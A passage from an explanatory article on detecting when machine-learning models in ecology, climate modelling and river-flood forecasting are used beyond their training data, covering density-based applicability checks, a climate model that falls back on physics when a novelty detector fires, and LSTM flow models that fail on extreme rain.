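Like the grid operator's original distance score, the index considers only the nearest training point, even if that point is isolated or mistaken. In *Estimation of local training data point densities* (2024), Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues therefore count the training points within the threshold distance of a location. The count is zero outside the area of applicability. In their simulations, predictions were generally more accurate where the count was higher, and the count added information beyond the distance to the nearest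 point. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that calculates both measures.

Besides drawing a yes-or-no boundary, the published version of the method can convert the index into an expected error, so a user who needs an error below 0.05, for example, can choose a stricter limit. It estimates the relation between index and error by leaving out larger and larger clusters of training data, so that the model must predict less and less familiar points. This works only up to the greatest dissimilarity within the training data. The grid operator could estimate the error at 34 °C by leaving out all days above 32 °C, but the records contain no data for estimating the error at 41 °C.

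### A climate model that switches off its learned part

Maps leave the user to decide what to do about a flag. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, built the response into the model. They used a physics-based climate model with grid cells about 200 km wide, too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms. Neural networks added a correction, which they had learned from a much more detailed simulation with 3 km cells. For each column of air x,

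rate of change = physics + η(x) × learned correction

where η is 1 if the detector considers the column familiar and 0 if it considers it novel. In a novel column, the model therefore falls back on the physics alone. Without a detector, errors in the correction can build up from step to step.

The team compared two detectors. One, the minimum-maximum check, accepts a column if its temperature at each of 79 heights is within the training range for that height. Like MESS, it can't detect an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

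The other detector, a one-class support vector machine, stores a small selection of training columns xᵢ with weights αᵢ and calculates

score = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ × (distance from x to xᵢ)²)

The detector flags a column as novel if its score is below a cutoff. The constant γ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. For example, with one variable, stored values of −2 and 2 weighted 0.5 each, and γ = 1, the score is 0.5 at 2 but only 0.018 at 0. With a cutoff of 0.1, the detector would flag 0, even though it is halfway between the stored values and would pass a minimum-maximum check. Sanford and colleagues set their cutoff at the lowest score of any training column, so the detector accepted all the training data.

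They ran each version for a year and compared its averages with those of the detailed simulation. The table gives the RMSE for air temperature at about 1.5 km, rain, and the total water vapour above each point:

| Correction and detector | Columns flagged | Temperature (°C) | Rain (mm per day) | Vapour (kg per m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Temperature and humidity, no detector | – | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
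| The same, support vector machine | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
| With wind, no detector (crashed after 38 days) | – | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| With wind, minimum-maximum check | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
| With wind, support vector machine | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| With wind, support vector machine that also uses humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

Correcting the wind as well made the model unstable. Without a detector, the upper atmosphere over the equator grew hotter until the simulation crashed after 38 days. Both detectors prevented the crash, but with the minimum-maximum check the model's errors were far larger than with no correction. The best version used the support vector machine that also used humidity, and its errors were lower than the uncorrected model's by 27% for temperature, 30% for rain and 15% for vapour.

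The two detectors that used only temperature flagged similar shares of columns, 35.7% and 40.0%, so the difference in error must come from which columns they flagged and when. The minimum-maximum check reacted only once the equatorial air was hotter than any in the training data. By then the warm error had formed, and it persisted even though the detector had switched off the correction in nearly every equatorial column. The support vector machine prevented the warming by reacting earlier, while each temperature was still within its training range. When the team chose a smaller γ, which makes similarity fade more slowly with distance, this detector also reacted too late and the warm error remained.

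The high share of flagged columns is surprising, because the training data came from the same simulated year that the team used for the comparison. Since the target weather was familiar, the novel states must have come largely from the model's own drift away from it. So the experiment shows that a detector can stop a learned component from amplifying its own errors, but it doesn't test an unprecedented climate. In a much warmer climate, the detector might flag most of the tropics permanently. The model would then be no worse there than the physics alone, but it would lose the correction where the climate had changed most.

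The results also come from one run per setting. Of the cutoffs tested, those that flagged 40% to 60% of columns gave the lowest errors, but another model might need a different cutoff. Replacing the abrupt switch with a gradual one made little difference, with temperature errors between 1.45 and 1.61 °C.

### River floods beyond the training range

Neural networks that forecast river flow also face extremes, and recent tests show that they can fail badly. Many are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a series of days in order and carry numbers forward as a memory. *HydroTuring* (2026) tests whether these models follow basic rules of hydrology by giving them artificial weather. One test increased the rain in steps up to ten times the largest storm. The flood-forecasting LSTM predicted that only 35 mm, or 7%, of the 526 mm of added rain would reach the river.

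In another test, the same network turned 34% of the rain into runoff, which is a plausible share. The share should rise in an extreme storm, because saturated soil can't absorb more water. A likely cause of the failure is the design of the network. In a standard LSTM, the final forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of memory outputs h, each of which stays between −1 and 1:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

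If b is 5 mm per day and the sizes of the weights add up to 60, the forecast can never exceed 65 mm per day, however much rain falls. Like a decision tree, such a network has a maximum forecast that depends on its training. The network also failed in dry conditions. After two years without rain, it still forecast the minimum flow it had learned from its training rivers.

Its only outputs were runoff and river flow, so it had no uncertainty estimate that could have risen. A forecaster would have seen a normal-looking flow after extreme rainfall. Comparing the rainfall with the maximum in the training data, as MESS does, could have flagged the unfamiliar input before the flood arrived.

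The outcome can also depend on a few missing training examples. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) trained a neural network to imitate HEC-RAS, a physics-based model of river flow, and tested it on the 2011 Mississippi flood, which was not in the training data. For a stretch of the river below Vicksburg, the network failed catastrophically if the researchers had set aside part of the training data for validation. Developers need held-back data to measure a model's error, but training without those data may leave the model unable to predict an extreme flood.

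Some flow models provide an uncertainty range. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) combines neural networks with a simple rainfall-runoff model and predicts quantiles, such as a flow that the river should exceed only 5% of the time. It identified extreme flows effectively, though it sometimes overestimated flows and raised false alarms. That is useful for rare floods, but it doesn't show that the range widens for floods larger than any in the training data. If a standard LSTM predicts the upper quantile directly, that quantile also has a ceiling. None of these three studies therefore shows an uncertainty estimate rising as the river left the training range.

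### What to do after a flag

The checks differ in what they treat as unfamiliar, and also in what a false alarm costs:

| Check | What counts as unfamiliar | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESS | a variable outside its range | mask the site or examine it | a usable prediction lost, or an expert's time |
| ExDet | the same, or a strange combination | mask the site or examine it | the same |
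| Area of applicability | a large distance to the nearest training point | mask the site or collect data there | a gap in the map, or unnecessary fieldwork |
| Sanford and colleagues' detector | low similarity to stored columns | use physics alone | the benefit of the correction |

Masking a site is simple, but the user loses the prediction. If a mask wrongly covers a valley where cane toads could live, wildlife officers may not look for them there. For a map of the distant future, a strict mask could remove most of the places people want to know about. Elith and colleagues mostly used novelty to decide which predictions to examine, then checked whether the fitted curves made biological sense. This keeps the prediction but requires an expert. That is practical for a single species map but less practical for a climate model that takes a step every 15 minutes.

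With an automatic fallback, a false alarm adds only the difference in error between the two models. Suppose the physics has a typical error of 2 °C, and the learned correction reduces it to 1.5 °C in familiar conditions but increases it to 5 °C in unfamiliar ones. Switching the correction off adds 0.5 °C of error after a false alarm and removes 3 °C after a correct one, so it reduces the average error if more than one flag in seven is correct. A detector whose flags are right only 15% of the time would just meet this standard, though it would be a poor reason to leave a forecast blank. This may be why Sanford and colleagues got their best results from detectors that flagged about half of all columns.

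False alarms still reduce accuracy. The correction for temperature and humidity was stable without a detector, and adding one increased all three errors by 4% to 10%, although it flagged only 2.5% of the columns. Each version was run only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

Weather centres could use the same kind of fallback. ECMWF publishes no novelty score for its AI ensemble, but if it did, forecasters could switch to its physics-based forecast when the score was high. This would help only if the physics-based forecast were better in those conditions. In the 2022 heat test, the AI ensembles gave better probabilities of record temperatures than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, so switching to the physics-based ensemble whenever record heat threatened would probably have made the forecasts worse. To choose a rule, a weather centre would have to compare both models on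 past forecasts with high novelty scores, and it would have the fewest cases for the most unfamiliar states.
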